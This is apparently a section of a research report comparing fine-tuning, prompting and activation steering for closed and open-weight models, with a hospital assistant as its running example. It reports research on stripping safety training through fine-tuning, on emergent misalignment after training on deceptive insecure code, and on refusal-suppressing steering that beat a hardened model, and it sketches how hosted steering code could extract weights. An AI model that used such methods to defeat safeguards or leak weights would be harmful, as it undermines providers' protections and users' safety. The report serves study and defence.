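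A badly chosen reward teaches the wrong behavior. Suppose every prompt in the hospital's set contains a false claim about a drug, and an answer earns 1 if it refuses and −1 if it complies. A model that refuses every request would get a perfect score. If half the prompts were instead legitimate questions, with 1 for complying and −1 for refusing, the same model would average zero. Chen and colleagues used supervised examples rather than rewards, but all their examples were refusals, and their models also refused some legitimate requests.

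Google's supervised tuning trains only a model's answers, while its reinforcement tuning also trains the reasoning the model writes before answering. Customers can use both, first teaching a format with examples and then improving the reasoning with rewards.

With all three methods, the customer can change the weights only by supplying data or scores. The hospital can choose the examples but not which layers the adapter covers, and it receives statistics about the training rather than the trained weights. Microsoft lets customers copy checkpoints of tuned models between their accounts on its cloud, but the weights stay hidden. On Google's service, the reward function receives the example and the model's response but none of the model's activations. The hospital could run a probe on an open-weight model as it processes Gemini's answers and use the probe's output as a reward, but the probe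 would measure the open-weight model's activations, not Gemini's.

### Closed models that customers can still tune

The table gives the position according to documents that the providers published or updated between May and November 2026.

| Provider and closed models | Method | Who can start a job | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | Supervised, preference | Active existing customers | New jobs end January 6, 2027; tuned models shut down January 14, 2027 |
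| Microsoft: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, with smaller versions | Depends on the model | Existing customers | Training until at least April 2027; deployments until October 2027 |
| Microsoft: GPT-5 | Reinforcement | Customers whom Microsoft approves | Base model retires February 6, 2027 |
| Microsoft: its own MAI models | Reinforcement | Private preview in June 2026 | No end date found |
| Amazon: Claude 3 Haiku | Supervised | Nobody | New jobs ended March 10, 2026; end of life September 10, 2026 |
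| Amazon: Nova 2 Lite, Nova Lite, Nova Micro and Nova Pro | Supervised | Customers of Amazon's cloud | No end date found |
| Google: Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Reinforcement | Customers of Google's cloud | No end date found |

Anthropic's fine-tuning service was always small. In July 2024, it began to let customers tune Claude 3 Haiku, then Anthropic's fastest and cheapest model, on Bedrock, the service through which AWS sells access to models. Anthropic's *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) reports that tuning the model to classify comments on internet forums raised its accuracy from 81.5% to 99.6% and cut tokens per query by 85%. These are the company's own figures for a narrow task, but on such tasks a small tuned model can replace a larger one.

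Claude 3 Haiku was the only Claude model listed in AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*, and customers could tune it only in the US West (Oregon) region. Tuning ended on March 10, 2026, when AWS moved the model to "Legacy" status, because AWS accepts no new fine-tuning jobs for Legacy models. AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* gives September 10, 2026 as the model's end of life in that region. Claude 3 Haiku stayed on the list of tunable models until at least July, which may explain why some accounts from the spring describe Claude tuning as still available. A few regions kept the untuned model until November.

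Google's offer is newer. Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* covers Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, both from Google's faster and cheaper line, but none of the larger Pro models. Training is available in one American and one European region, and customers have to use a beta version of the API.

Microsoft also sells OpenAI's models and sets its own dates for ending fine-tuning. In its June schedule, Microsoft promised existing customers that they could fine-tune GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini until at least April 1, 2027, and use the resulting models until October 1 of that year. The dates for the GPT-4.1 models and o4-mini are about two weeks later. New customers could start fine-tuning these models only until the base models retired. Most were scheduled to retire in the first half of October 2026, and o4-mini on October 16. A hospital that had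 fine-tuned GPT-4o mini through Microsoft could therefore keep its assistant more than eight months longer than OpenAI's direct customers could keep theirs.

GPT-5 is the most capable OpenAI model with a documented tuning service. In May, Microsoft moved reinforcement tuning for GPT-5 from preview to "gated" general availability, so customers get full support but need approval first (Microsoft, 2026). GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and by May Microsoft was already selling the newer GPT-5.5, which was not on its list of tunable models. OpenAI will shut down GPT-5 on its own API on December 11, 2026, and recommends GPT-6.1 Sol as the replacement.

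Microsoft has also begun to offer tuning for its own models. Microsoft AI's *Building a hill-climbing machine* describes Frontier Tuning, which uses reinforcement learning to train an MAI model on records of a company's own work. TaxHeal's *Frontier Tuning* (2026), a repost of the announcement, describes a private preview that customers join through Microsoft's engineers. One customer tuned MAI Code 2 Flash on its past corrections of code that broke an industry standard. Microsoft AI reports that the tuned model's fixes needed no rework in 44% of the cases where larger models' fixes did, at less than a tenth of the cost. The figure covers only cases where the larger models fell short, so it doesn't show that the tuned model was better overall.

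Customers can tune small or older closed models, and a few can tune GPT-5 with approval. None of these services covers GPT-6 Astra or a current Claude model. Private arrangements may exist, since providers do not publish every contract.

### Why OpenAI is closing its service

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service in steps. On May 7, 2026, it stopped accepting jobs from organizations that had never tuned a model. On July 2, it excluded those that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start jobs until January 6, 2027. OpenAI keeps tuned models running until their base models shut down. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions shut down on January 14, so a customer who tunes one of them on the last permitted day can use it for eight days.

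In 2024, OpenAI told customers that tuned models "remain entirely under your control". That promise concerned their data and did not include a copy of the model. OpenAI scheduled an earlier shutdown, on October 23, 2026, for GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest model in that family. It suggested that customers with tuned versions move to GPT-5 nano, which they could not tune and which will shut down on December 11.

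OpenAI told developers by email that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better than earlier ones. *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes the company's conclusion that "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster", so fewer uses require tuning. The drug experiment gives this explanation some support, since two hints in the prompt were enough to make GPT-4o refuse nearly all the illogical requests. Better models have also made tuning unnecessary for many formatting tasks.

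There is also evidence of continuing demand. In *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (2026), davevoutila of Microsoft wrote that hundreds of customers had processed trillions of tokens with tuned versions of the two models, which is why Microsoft extended the models' training period. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, one user noted that OpenAI offered only GPT-4.1 models for supervised tuning and only o4-mini for reinforcement tuning. Demand for tuning these year-old models is a poor measure of how many people would tune GPT-5.5 or GPT-6. Another user guessed that OpenAI needed the computing power for other purposes.

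According to Sawers, Laurie Voss of Arize, which makes monitoring tools for AI systems, told developers that a few companies with their own machine-learning teams now train models more than ever, while most others work on the prompts, tools and tests around a model. If he is right, both groups would have reason to leave OpenAI's service. The first would want more control over training than it gave them, and the second would no longer need it. Arize sells to the second group, so its view of the market is not neutral.

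### Services that train open-weight models

A company without its own hardware can also pay another company to train an open-weight model. Thinking Machines Lab introduced such a service in *Announcing Tinker* (2025). At launch, the service trained models from the Llama and Qwen families, including one with 235 billion weights.

OpenAI's service took a training file and returned a finished model, while Tinker exposes the individual steps of training. One command runs examples through the model and calculates how each adapter weight should change, another applies the changes, and a third generates text from the current version. Customers write a program that can call these commands in any order. They can also define their own loss function on the model's log-probabilities, which the closed services do not allow.

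Tinker also trains LoRA adapters, but customers can download them, load the original open-weight model on another machine, add the adapter, and continue without Thinking Machines. Once the hospital had loaded both parts, it could also read the activations and add a steering vector. An adapter from OpenAI would not be useful in the same way, because using it means computing W + BA, and only OpenAI and its cloud partners have W.

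Tuning an open-weight model through a managed service does not guarantee that the customer can take the tuned model off the provider's servers, so a customer should check the export terms before training. Microsoft's list of tunable models for Foundry includes Llama 3.3 70B and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b, and Bedrock's includes several Llama models. Retirement schedules for these models can be as short as those for closed models. AWS moved the last of the Llama models on its tuning list to Legacy status on September 30, 2026, so under its rules none of them accept new tuning jobs. Anyone can still download Llama 3.3 and train it elsewhere, which is impossible with Claude 3 Haiku.

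### How fine-tuning can weaken safety training

Before releasing a model, developers train it to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning changes the model further and can undo some of that training, even when the customer doesn't intend it.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) measured the effect in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* They tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service and Llama 2 7B Chat on their own machines. They gave each model 330 harmful requests from 11 categories and had GPT-4 grade the answers from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of answers that received the worst grade. Alpaca and Dolly are public collections of ordinary instructions and answers. The starting values differ because the experiments used different system prompts.

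| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo before | GPT-3.5 Turbo after | Llama 2 7B Chat before | Llama 2 7B Chat after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% | 88.8% | 0.3% | 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% | 91.8% | 0.3% | 80.0% |
| Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% | 33.9% | 0.6% | 18.8% |

Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on the 10 examples cost less than 20 cents. The Alpaca and Dolly results matter more for honest customers, since neither dataset was designed to remove refusals. One likely reason for the damage is that their examples train the model to comply with almost every request. Adding safety examples to the training data reduced the damage but did not eliminate it.

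These models are now old, and providers have since improved their screening, but the screening has not been reliable. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) reports that researchers used tuning services to remove most of the safeguards from models by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. This casts doubt on Anthropic's 2024 claim that its tuning technique preserved the Claude 3 family's low risk of harmful outputs. The researchers were trying to break the models, though, so the claim may well hold for tuning on ordinary business data.

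Training data can also change a model's behavior on subjects that the data never mentions. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues used OpenAI's service to tune GPT-4o on 6,000 programming examples in which the model's answer contained a security flaw that it didn't disclose to the user. They then asked the tuned model eight open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20% of its answers expressed hostile aims, gave dangerous advice or were otherwise classed by the researchers as misaligned. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to these questions.

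A model tuned on secure code showed no such change, and neither did one tuned on examples in which the user requested the same insecure code for a security class. So the insecure code was not enough to cause the change, and the apparent intent to deceive the user seems to have mattered. The 20% figure comes from questions that the researchers selected because they brought out the behavior. On a broader set that they had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%. The model tuned on insecure code without the class request still refused most harmful requests, unlike the models that Qi and colleagues had trained on harmful examples, so a test that counted only refusals could have missed the problem.

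Training on bad medical advice has a similar effect, which is more directly relevant to the hospital. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, tuned open-weight models on text in which an assistant gave subtly harmful advice about health, money or extreme sports. Up to 40% of the tuned models' answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, and nearly all the answers were coherent. The effect appeared even in a model with half a billion weights, and in a larger model tuned with a single rank-1 adapter. A hospital might train on bad advice by accident if it used old chat records in which the assistant agreed with patients' false claims. No experiment here shows how many such records it would take to cause harm.

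More capable models are not necessarily safer in this respect. In January 2026, Betley and colleagues published a version of their study in *Nature* that reported misaligned answers in up to half of cases for some models.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, found that reinforcement tuning can cause the problem too, when the reward favors incorrect answers. Training the affected model on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored its earlier behavior. They also compared activations before and after tuning and found a pattern, associated with a toxic character, whose strength predicted whether a model would be misaligned. OpenAI can run that check on any model it tunes, but the hospital can't see the model's activations, so it would have to look for side effects by asking the assistant questions on many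 subjects other than drugs.

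## Whether prompting or fine-tuning can reproduce steering

Closed-model customers cannot steer, but all of them can write prompts and a few can still fine-tune. How much they lose depends on whether those methods can do the same work. Suppose the hospital steers an open-weight assistant against sycophancy, and an engineer proposes to replace the vector with a written instruction. The two versions of the assistant could be the same in three senses:

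- Same internal state: at every token, the model computes the same activations with the instruction as with the vector.
- Same output on one input: both versions give the same answer to one patient's message.
- Same behavior across many inputs: over thousands of conversations, both correct false claims about equally often, and their answers are equally good.

If the two methods matched in the first sense on every input, they would also match in the other two, because the later layers would receive identical numbers. The hospital needs only the third. The first matters to researchers who use steering to study how a model works, or who take a successful steering attack as a sign that some prompt could do the same.

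### Why a steered state almost never has a matching prompt

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that prompting almost surely cannot match steering in the first sense. The title refers to the function that takes a prompt and returns the activations at one layer, which would be surjective if every point in the activation space had a prompt that produced it.

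The proof starts from the fact that there are finitely many prompts of any given length. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, for example, there are 10^5000 possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. Each prompt produces one point in the space of possible activations, and because that space is continuous, prompts can reach almost none of it. Steering shifts the activations from one of these points by αv, and a prompt can reproduce the result only if it produces exactly the shifted activations.

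Counting alone does not settle the matter, because a steering vector isn't random. The software computes it from the same model that produces the points, so the two might line up. To rule this out, Mishra and colleagues take two different prompts, s and s′. Let r be what the steered model computes for s just before the software adds the vector, and let r′ be what the unsteered model computes for s′. With θ for the weights, they define

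g(θ) = ‖r′ − (r + αv)‖²

which is zero only if s′ reproduces the steered state. Every term depends on the weights through a real-analytic function, meaning one that equals its own power series around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set so thin that a random draw has no chance of hitting it, as a random point in a square has no chance of falling on a given line. It is therefore enough to find one setting of the weights for which g is not zero. Mishra and colleagues construct such settings for each way in which the two prompts can differ.

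The proof covers random vectors and the difference-of-means vectors that most steering research uses. If someone designs a vector to force a match at one token, the match almost surely breaks at the next.

The proof assumes that the network's internal functions are smooth, that its weights start from a random draw, and that training takes a finite number of steps. According to earlier work by Nikolaou and colleagues, such training preserves the property. For a difference-of-means vector, each side needs at least two example prompts, and the examples must vary in length and wording. The proof also assumes that the vector is added at every token and that activations are exact real numbers, whereas computers round them.

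Mishra and colleagues looked for prompts that reproduce steered activations in three small open-weight models, Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen 2.5 0.5B and Gemma 3 1B. They tested two steering vectors, one that suppressed refusals and one that induced an "evil" persona, with ten prompts each. They used SipIt, an algorithm that recovers a prompt from its activations. It tries every token in the vocabulary at the first position, keeps the one that matches, and moves to the next. SipIt recovered the original prompts from unsteered activations in all three models. On steered activations, it failed at the first token every time. When the researchers made it accept the nearest token instead, it mostly rebuilt the original prompt, which produced an unsteered answer.

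SipIt searches only prompts of the same length as the original, so the researchers also tried longer ones, with up to 64 examples of compliance with harmful requests placed before a new harmful request. With 32 or 64 examples, Llama often stopped refusing, as it did under steering, but its activations were further from the steered ones than with no examples.

These searches cover a tiny share of possible prompts, so the general claim depends on the proof. The proof has a gap because a computer can represent only finitely many states, and rounding could make two different states identical. Mishra and colleagues also found no match in a version of Llama rounded to four bits per weight. The proof does not rule out prompts that produce a state very close to a steered one, which they leave to future work.

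### The same words from different states

Patients read the assistant's text, not its activations, so the hospital can reasonably ask why an exact internal match should matter. The proof applies to a steering vector of any size, even one too weak to change a single word. In that case, the unsteered model gives the same answer from a different internal state. Many states lead to the same text because the program turns each set of scores into one token. At a temperature near zero, it picks "identical" whether that word's score leads by a tenth of a point or by five.

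In one of their own experiments, Mishra and colleagues put a steered answer into the prompt and told Llama 3.2 1B to copy it. The model reproduced the answer word for word, but its activations still did not match those of the steered model, so the prompt reproduced steering in the second sense but not the first. Such a prompt has no practical use, because the hospital would need the steered answer before it could write the prompt.

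Even two prompts that ask for the same behavior do not produce exactly the same activations. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) compared the activations of Llama 3.2 3B under different instructions that all asked for sycophancy, and also trained a steering method to imitate such instructions. From layer 10 onward, steering reproduced the activations under an instruction more closely than an equivalent instruction did. If rewording a prompt changes the activations more than switching from prompting to steering does, a difference in activations is weak evidence of a difference in behavior.

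Other work converts prompts into vectors directly. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) used 30 prompts from a German-language task on Gemma 2 2B, each with a text ending that an algorithm had optimized to produce the target behavior. The average change these endings made to the activations served as a steering vector, which reproduced the behavior on 20 of the 30 prompts at strength 1 and on 24 at strength 2. Vectors made from each prompt's own ending reproduced it on only 15 and 19. The study calls steering vectors and text endings equivalent, which is compatible with the proof because the study measured behavior. But algorithms that optimize such endings usually need the model's gradients, so a customer with only API access could not run them on a closed model.

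### AxBench: prompting against steering on 500 concepts

Checking the third sense of "the same" requires a large test. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is one, built around concepts that a model should work into its answers, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. It used the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, at two layers each, with 500 concepts per layer. Each concept had 144 training examples, half of which expressed it.

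For the test, the models answered ordinary instructions that had nothing to do with the concept. A language model graded each answer 0, 1 or 2 on whether it included the concept (c), followed the instruction (i) and read fluently (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

Grades of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, and a zero for any grade makes the score zero. A steered model that mentions the bridge in every sentence but ignores the question therefore scores zero.

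The researchers helped the steering methods somewhat by tuning their strength for each concept, trying 14 strengths on five instructions and using the best one on five others. Prompting and fine-tuning have no such setting. For prompting, another language model received the concept and wrote an instruction to place before the question.

| Method | Average | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 |
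|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.698 | 0.731 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | 0.777 | 0.764 | 0.701 | 0.722 |
| Full fine-tuning (20 concepts) | 0.676 | – | – | 0.637 | 0.714 |
| LoRA | 0.615 | 0.602 | 0.580 | 0.637 | 0.641 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.630 | 0.401 | 0.633 | 0.509 |
| Difference of means | 0.239 | 0.322 | 0.158 | 0.297 | 0.178 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.177 | 0.151 |

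Difference of means, the basic recipe for a steering vector, scored about a quarter as much as prompting. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, learns a single direction from the examples and came closest to prompting among the steering methods. Sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break activations into many features, each with its own direction, produced poor steering vectors in these tests. Wu and colleagues count LoReFT as fine-tuning, but it trains a change to the activations, so it requires the same access as steering.

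Prompting improved the most with the larger model. On the 2B model, LoReFT scored about the same as prompting, and ReFT-r1 at layer 10 scored slightly lower. On the 9B model, prompting scored at least 0.29 higher than every other method.

Wu and colleagues also tested how well each method detects a concept in existing text, and difference of means did as well as any other method. A direction that detects a concept reliably can still work poorly for making a model produce it.

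The design favors prompting in one respect, because every concept came with a short written description, which is what a prompt needs. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that many of the concepts concern particular words, and none resembles the case of a patient who repeats a false claim four times. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, partly dispute the result for sparse autoencoders. They brought sparse autoencoders close to the LoRA score with a better procedure for choosing and labeling features, but LoRA scored well below prompting, so prompting still leads.

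Whether prompting can match steering also depends on the type of behavior. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compared the two on Llama 3.1 8B across several categories. Steering did slightly better on personality traits, with an average trait score of 90.8 against 87.9 for prompting, and on misaligned behavior, with 71.3 against 69.4. Prompting did much better at imitating public figures, scoring 89.1 against 51.4 for steering. A name in a prompt lets the model draw on everything it has learned about that person, while a single steering direction seems to carry much less information. The hospital's problem is a tendency to agree, which is closer to a personality trait than to imitating a public figure.

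### Steering that imitates a prompt

A prompt influences later tokens through attention, and the arithmetic of one attention head shows how close this is to steering. The head's output o is a weighted average of vectors from earlier tokens, with weights that add up to 1. Suppose someone adds one token to the prompt, which contributes a vector u and receives weight a. The other weights shrink in proportion, and the output becomes

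(1 − a)o + au = o + a(u − o)

The added token has the effect of a steering vector, u − o, with strength a. The model recomputes a at each position, so the same instruction can strongly affect one word and barely affect the next. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) shows that, conversely, changing one token's representation can reproduce the effect of an added prompt token on an attention head. This result holds only if everything else in the model stays fixed, but in a whole model each layer's output changes the input to the next.

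Heyman and Vandeputte measured this effect in full models. They had a model answer a question with a trait-inducing instruction in the prompt, then ran the same answer through the model without the instruction. The difference in activations at each token is the instruction's contribution. For sycophancy, this contribution varied across tokens, whereas ordinary steering adds the same amount at every token. It was large at sentence boundaries and at points where the answer could turn toward or away from flattery, and small elsewhere.

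Their method, Prompt Steering Replacement (PSR), lets the strength vary:

h becomes h + α·λ(h)·v, with λ(h) = max(0, wᵀh + c)

Here w and c are learned numbers that set the strength at each token from the activations. The gates that Tripathi and colleagues used in the medical experiment were similar, but they opened or closed once per user message. The main version of PSR acts at every layer, and training moves its activations closer to those the prompt produced. In the persona tests, Heyman and Vandeputte discarded answers that were incoherent or lacked the trait, so the method learned only from prompts that had worked.

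The table compares PSR at all layers with prompting and with difference-of-means steering at one layer. The persona scores measure how strongly the models showed three unwanted traits (evil, sycophancy and hallucination). The steering strength was set so that steered text was as coherent as prompted text.

| Test | Prompting | Difference of means | PSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| AxBench, Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | 0.731 | 0.178 | 0.871 |
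| AxBench, Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 1.075 | 0.322 | 1.120 |
| Personas, Llama 3.2 3B | 91.5 | 28.9 | 92.5 |
| Personas, Llama 3.1 8B | 95.7 | 30.2 | 96.4 |
| Personas, Qwen 2.5 7B | 71.6 | 34.8 | 83.9 |

Most of the gap in AxBench therefore arose because earlier methods applied their vectors crudely. PSR's narrow lead over prompting is less certain. On AxBench, a stronger language model wrote the training answers, so PSR may have learned from better examples than the small model could produce from a prompt. On Gemma 2 2B, PSR also gave noticeably less relevant answers than prompting did. The persona tests measured how well each method induces bad traits, whereas the hospital wants to suppress one.

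Steering worked less well for instructions about format, such as writing in a set number of sections. A single vector can make a model more likely to use sections, but it can't specify how many. For these tasks, a version of PSR trained to produce the same words worked better than the one trained to produce the same activations. The table shows how often the models followed the instruction.

| Model | Prompting | PSR at all layers | Prompting plus PSR at one layer |
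|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 mini | 72.5% | 69.0% | 89.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 66.8% | 68.7% | 83.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 61.8% | 61.1% | 85.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 85.7% | 71.9% | 93.1% |

The last column is the most relevant to access because an API-only customer can write the prompt but cannot add the steering. On all four models, adding steering to a prompt made the model follow more instructions than the prompt alone did, but lowered coherence by up to six points. A better prompt might also produce part of that gain, though the experiment did not include a search for one.

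### A steering vector as a change to the weights

Fine-tuning has a closer mathematical relationship to steering than prompting does. The last step of a layer's feedforward network multiplies a vector x by a weight matrix W, adds a fixed vector b called the bias, and adds the result to the residual stream h:

h at the next layer = h + Wx + b

If the software adds αv at the same place, the result is

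h + Wx + b + αv = h + Wx + (b + αv)

so steering with a constant vector has exactly the same effect as replacing the bias b with b + αv. *Why Steering Works* (2026) uses this identity to treat steering as a special case of changing a model's weights. If a model has no bias at that point, as in the Llama family, its operator can add one that equals αv. This gives a match in the first sense, and so in all three, for every input.

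The identity covers only the simplest kind of steering, which adds the same vector to every token. A bias acts on every token of every request, including the patient's own words, so it cannot reproduce a vector that the software adds only to the latest token, or only when a detector picks up pressure from the user.

Hosted services usually train LoRA adapters, which change matrices and leave biases alone. An adapter of rank 1 consists of two lists of numbers. With A and B written as columns, it adds

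B(Aᵀx)

to the layer's output. Aᵀx is a single number, so the addition always points along B, as a steering vector would. Its size depends on x, however, and therefore on the text. The adapter acts like a steering vector only if Aᵀx is nearly constant.

Some language models have activation coordinates that are unusually large and change little from one input to the next. Suppose that one coordinate of x stays near 100, within 6 either way. Someone with the weights could set A to 0.01 at that coordinate and to zero everywhere else, and set B to αv. Then

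Aᵀx = 0.01 × (100 ± 6) = 1 ± 0.06

and the adapter adds between 0.94αv and 1.06αv. A steering strength of 2 would vary between 1.88 and 2.12, which is unlikely to make much difference. This adapter needs no training, because its author can calculate every number in it.

The method fails with an ordinary coordinate. If the coordinate ranges from −3 to 3, for example, Aᵀx changes sign, so the adapter pushes the assistant away from sycophancy at some tokens and toward it at others. Even a suitable coordinate may take a very different value at a few tokens, such as the first one in the text, so whoever builds the adapter would have to check it across many inputs.

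A rank-one adapter is a more natural match for steering whose strength depends on the text. In PSR, the addition wherever λ is above zero is

αv(wᵀh + c) = αv(wᵀh) + αcv

The first part has the form of a rank-one adapter that takes h as input, and the second is a bias. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) describes this relationship generally, as a rank-one LoRA update restricted to a single direction. *The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) proves a similar theorem for steering with sparse autoencoder features. The theorem holds where the model is approximately linear, and it also requires a bias term alongside the adapter.

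*First-Order Steering* (2026) converts an adapter into a steering vector by estimating the adapter's effect on the activations for many inputs and finding the fixed vector with the smallest average squared error. That vector is the mean effect, so the conversion loses how the adapter's effect varies between inputs.

### Why the equivalence does not help a fine-tuning customer

The rank-one construction requires setting the entries of A and B directly, but a customer of a closed fine-tuning service can supply only examples or scores. Without access to the activations, the hospital also could not compute v for the closed model or find a nearly constant coordinate.

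The hospital could instead steer an open-weight model, collect its answers, and upload them as training examples for the closed model. Training would then change the adapter in whatever way makes those answers more likely. The tuned model might behave like the steered one on similar questions, which is a match in the third sense, but its activations need not shift along a single direction. Tuning can also change behavior on subjects the examples don't cover, as the experiments with insecure code showed.

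For a fixed change in behavior, fine-tuning may be an adequate substitute for steering, or even better. On AxBench, LoRA scored 0.615 after training only on examples that expressed the concept. Difference of means, a basic steering method, scored 0.239 even though it also used examples without the concept. A hospital that always wants the same firm assistant has little reason to prefer basic steering to a well-tuned model.

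The customer cannot adjust the strength of the tuning, because a service that hosts a finished private model offers no setting for it. Someone who holds the weights can multiply the adapter by any number before adding it to W, or change that number between requests. The hospital could tune a mild, a medium and a strong version and send each patient to one of them, but it would have only those three strengths and could not change the strength within an answer. On Microsoft's platform, it would also pay three hourly hosting fees.

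### What prompts and tuned models do not replace

Steering is useful when an operator wants more or less of a quality, because its strength can be adjusted. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) steered 13 open-weight models, with up to 70 billion weights, as the models wrote summaries. The table shows the average sentiment of the news summaries written by the smallest Llama 3 model, where negative numbers mean gloomier text.

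| Control | Average sentiment |
|---|---|
| Steering, strength −2 | −0.55 |
| Steering, strength −1 | −0.30 |
| Prompt for a negative tone | −0.30 |
| Neutral prompt | −0.08 |
| Steering, strength 1 | 0.20 |
| Prompt for a positive tone | 0.27 |
| Steering, strength 2 | 0.79 |

An operator could also write prompts that ask for a "slightly" or "extremely" positive tone, though Braun and colleagues did not test such fine steps. The operator would have to find out by trial how much each word changes the tone, whereas a steering strength can take any value. However, beyond a strength of about 2 in either direction, the models invented facts to fit the tone and then began to repeat themselves. Prompting hardly affected the quality of the summaries.

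Braun and colleagues also found that steering gave more control than prompting on smaller models, but that the two were equally effective on larger ones. In AxBench, prompting pulled ahead of steering as model size rose from 2 to 9 billion weights. If this trend continues, customers of the strongest closed models lose less by not having steering than the results for small models suggest, though only someone with access to those models' activations could check. Combining the two methods still gave the strongest control in the summarization tests. With a matching prompt, Gemma 3 12B needed a steering strength of about 0.5 to produce a sentiment shift that took about 1.5 without one.

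Steering also adds no text to the conversation, whereas a system message is text that a user can ask the model to reveal, argue against, or contradict with another instruction. This difference also matters when testing a model's behavior. A researcher who wants to know what a model does when it does not suspect a test can hardly ask for that in the prompt, because the request would mention the test. Users can still sway a steered model by argument, since their words change the activations to which the software adds the vector. Tripathi and colleagues' steered models still gave way to some insistent patients.

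Mishra and colleagues' tests of refusal provide the clearest case of steering succeeding where text failed. They gave several models 572 harmful requests and counted the answers that contained no standard refusal phrase. One attack used only text, forcing the answer to begin with the word "Here", and the other steered the model away from refusing. With ordinary Llama 3 8B, the rate rose from 3.8% to 92.8% with the text attack and to 99.0% with steering, so steering added little. They also tested a version of the model that its developers had trained to keep refusing even when its activations are disturbed. On that version, steering succeeded in 91.0% of cases and the text attack in none.

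A more elaborate prompt might have gotten past the second model's refusals too, and an answer without a refusal phrase is not necessarily harmful or useful. Even so, the second model would have seemed perfectly safe if tested only with that one text attack, while steering would have shown that it had almost no protection. Which result matters depends on access, since people who download the weights can steer the model and API-only customers cannot. Many API-only customers could not use the text attack either, because newer Claude models reject prefill.

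## How steering can be offered without releasing the weights

Steering requires reading and changing a model's activations, but the company that runs the model can do this for the user. The user sends a request, the company's software changes the activations, and the user receives the steered text while the weights stay on the server. Several organizations have built services like this, which differ mainly in what users can send and see.

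### Three designs for hosted steering

In the simplest design, the provider prepares a menu of named features, each with its own direction in the activations. The user picks a feature and a strength. If the provider had found an "agrees with the user" feature and left it on the menu, the hospital could set its strength to a negative value.

A second design lets users supply their own vectors. The hospital would send the vector as a list of numbers, along with a layer and a strength. The provider must either return activations on request, so the hospital can compute the vector, or build the vector from examples that the hospital uploads. If the model has open weights, the hospital could instead compute the vector on a rented machine and use the hosted version for its daily traffic.

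In the third design, users send code that the provider runs inside the forward pass (the computation from the input to the next-token scores). The hospital could then use the gated method of Tripathi and colleagues, in which detector outputs determine when and how strongly to steer.

| Design | The user sends | The user receives | Who chooses the direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menu of features | A feature and a strength | Text | The provider |
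| User-supplied vector | A vector, a layer and a strength | Text, and activations if the provider returns them | The user |
| User-supplied code | A program | Whatever the program saves and the provider allows | The user |

Running user code comes closest to "de facto white-box" access, and it can leak the weights if the provider sets no limits. Suppose the code can record both the input x and the output y = Wx of one matrix with 4,096 rows and columns. After 4,096 tokens with linearly independent inputs, the user can line up the inputs as the columns of a matrix X and the outputs as the columns of Y. Then Y = WX, and so

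W = YX⁻¹

A text of 4,096 tokens is only about 3,000 words long. Rounding would make the copy slightly inexact, and the user would have to repeat the procedure for every matrix. Still, a provider that wants to keep its weights secret would have to limit which activations users can read and how many. Users cannot copy the weights this way through a steering menu that returns only text.

### Anthropic's Beta Steering API

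In 2024, Anthropic let the public talk to "Golden Gate Claude", a version of Claude that it had steered toward the Golden Gate Bridge. It also invited developers to apply to test a Beta Steering API. Testers could steer a subset of Claude's internal features and would receive documentation and example code. The Decoder's *Anthropic's "Beta Steering API" offers developers a sneak peek* linked the API to the company's recent interpretability research.

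Under the terms of Anthropic's sign-up form, testers could not use the API in production systems or customer-facing apps, and they had to agree not to use steering to cause harm or get around Claude's ethical training. Anthropic could monitor their requests and end their access at any time for any reason. The hospital could have experimented with a less sycophantic Claude but not let patients use it.

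The steering API's current status is unclear, because Anthropic does not seem to have announced either a general release or a closure. Anthropic's *Available beta and research preview features* (2026), a list from April, does not include a steering API among its nine entries. Its absence is only weak evidence that the API has ended, because most of the entries are products such as Claude for Word and only one is under the heading for API developers.

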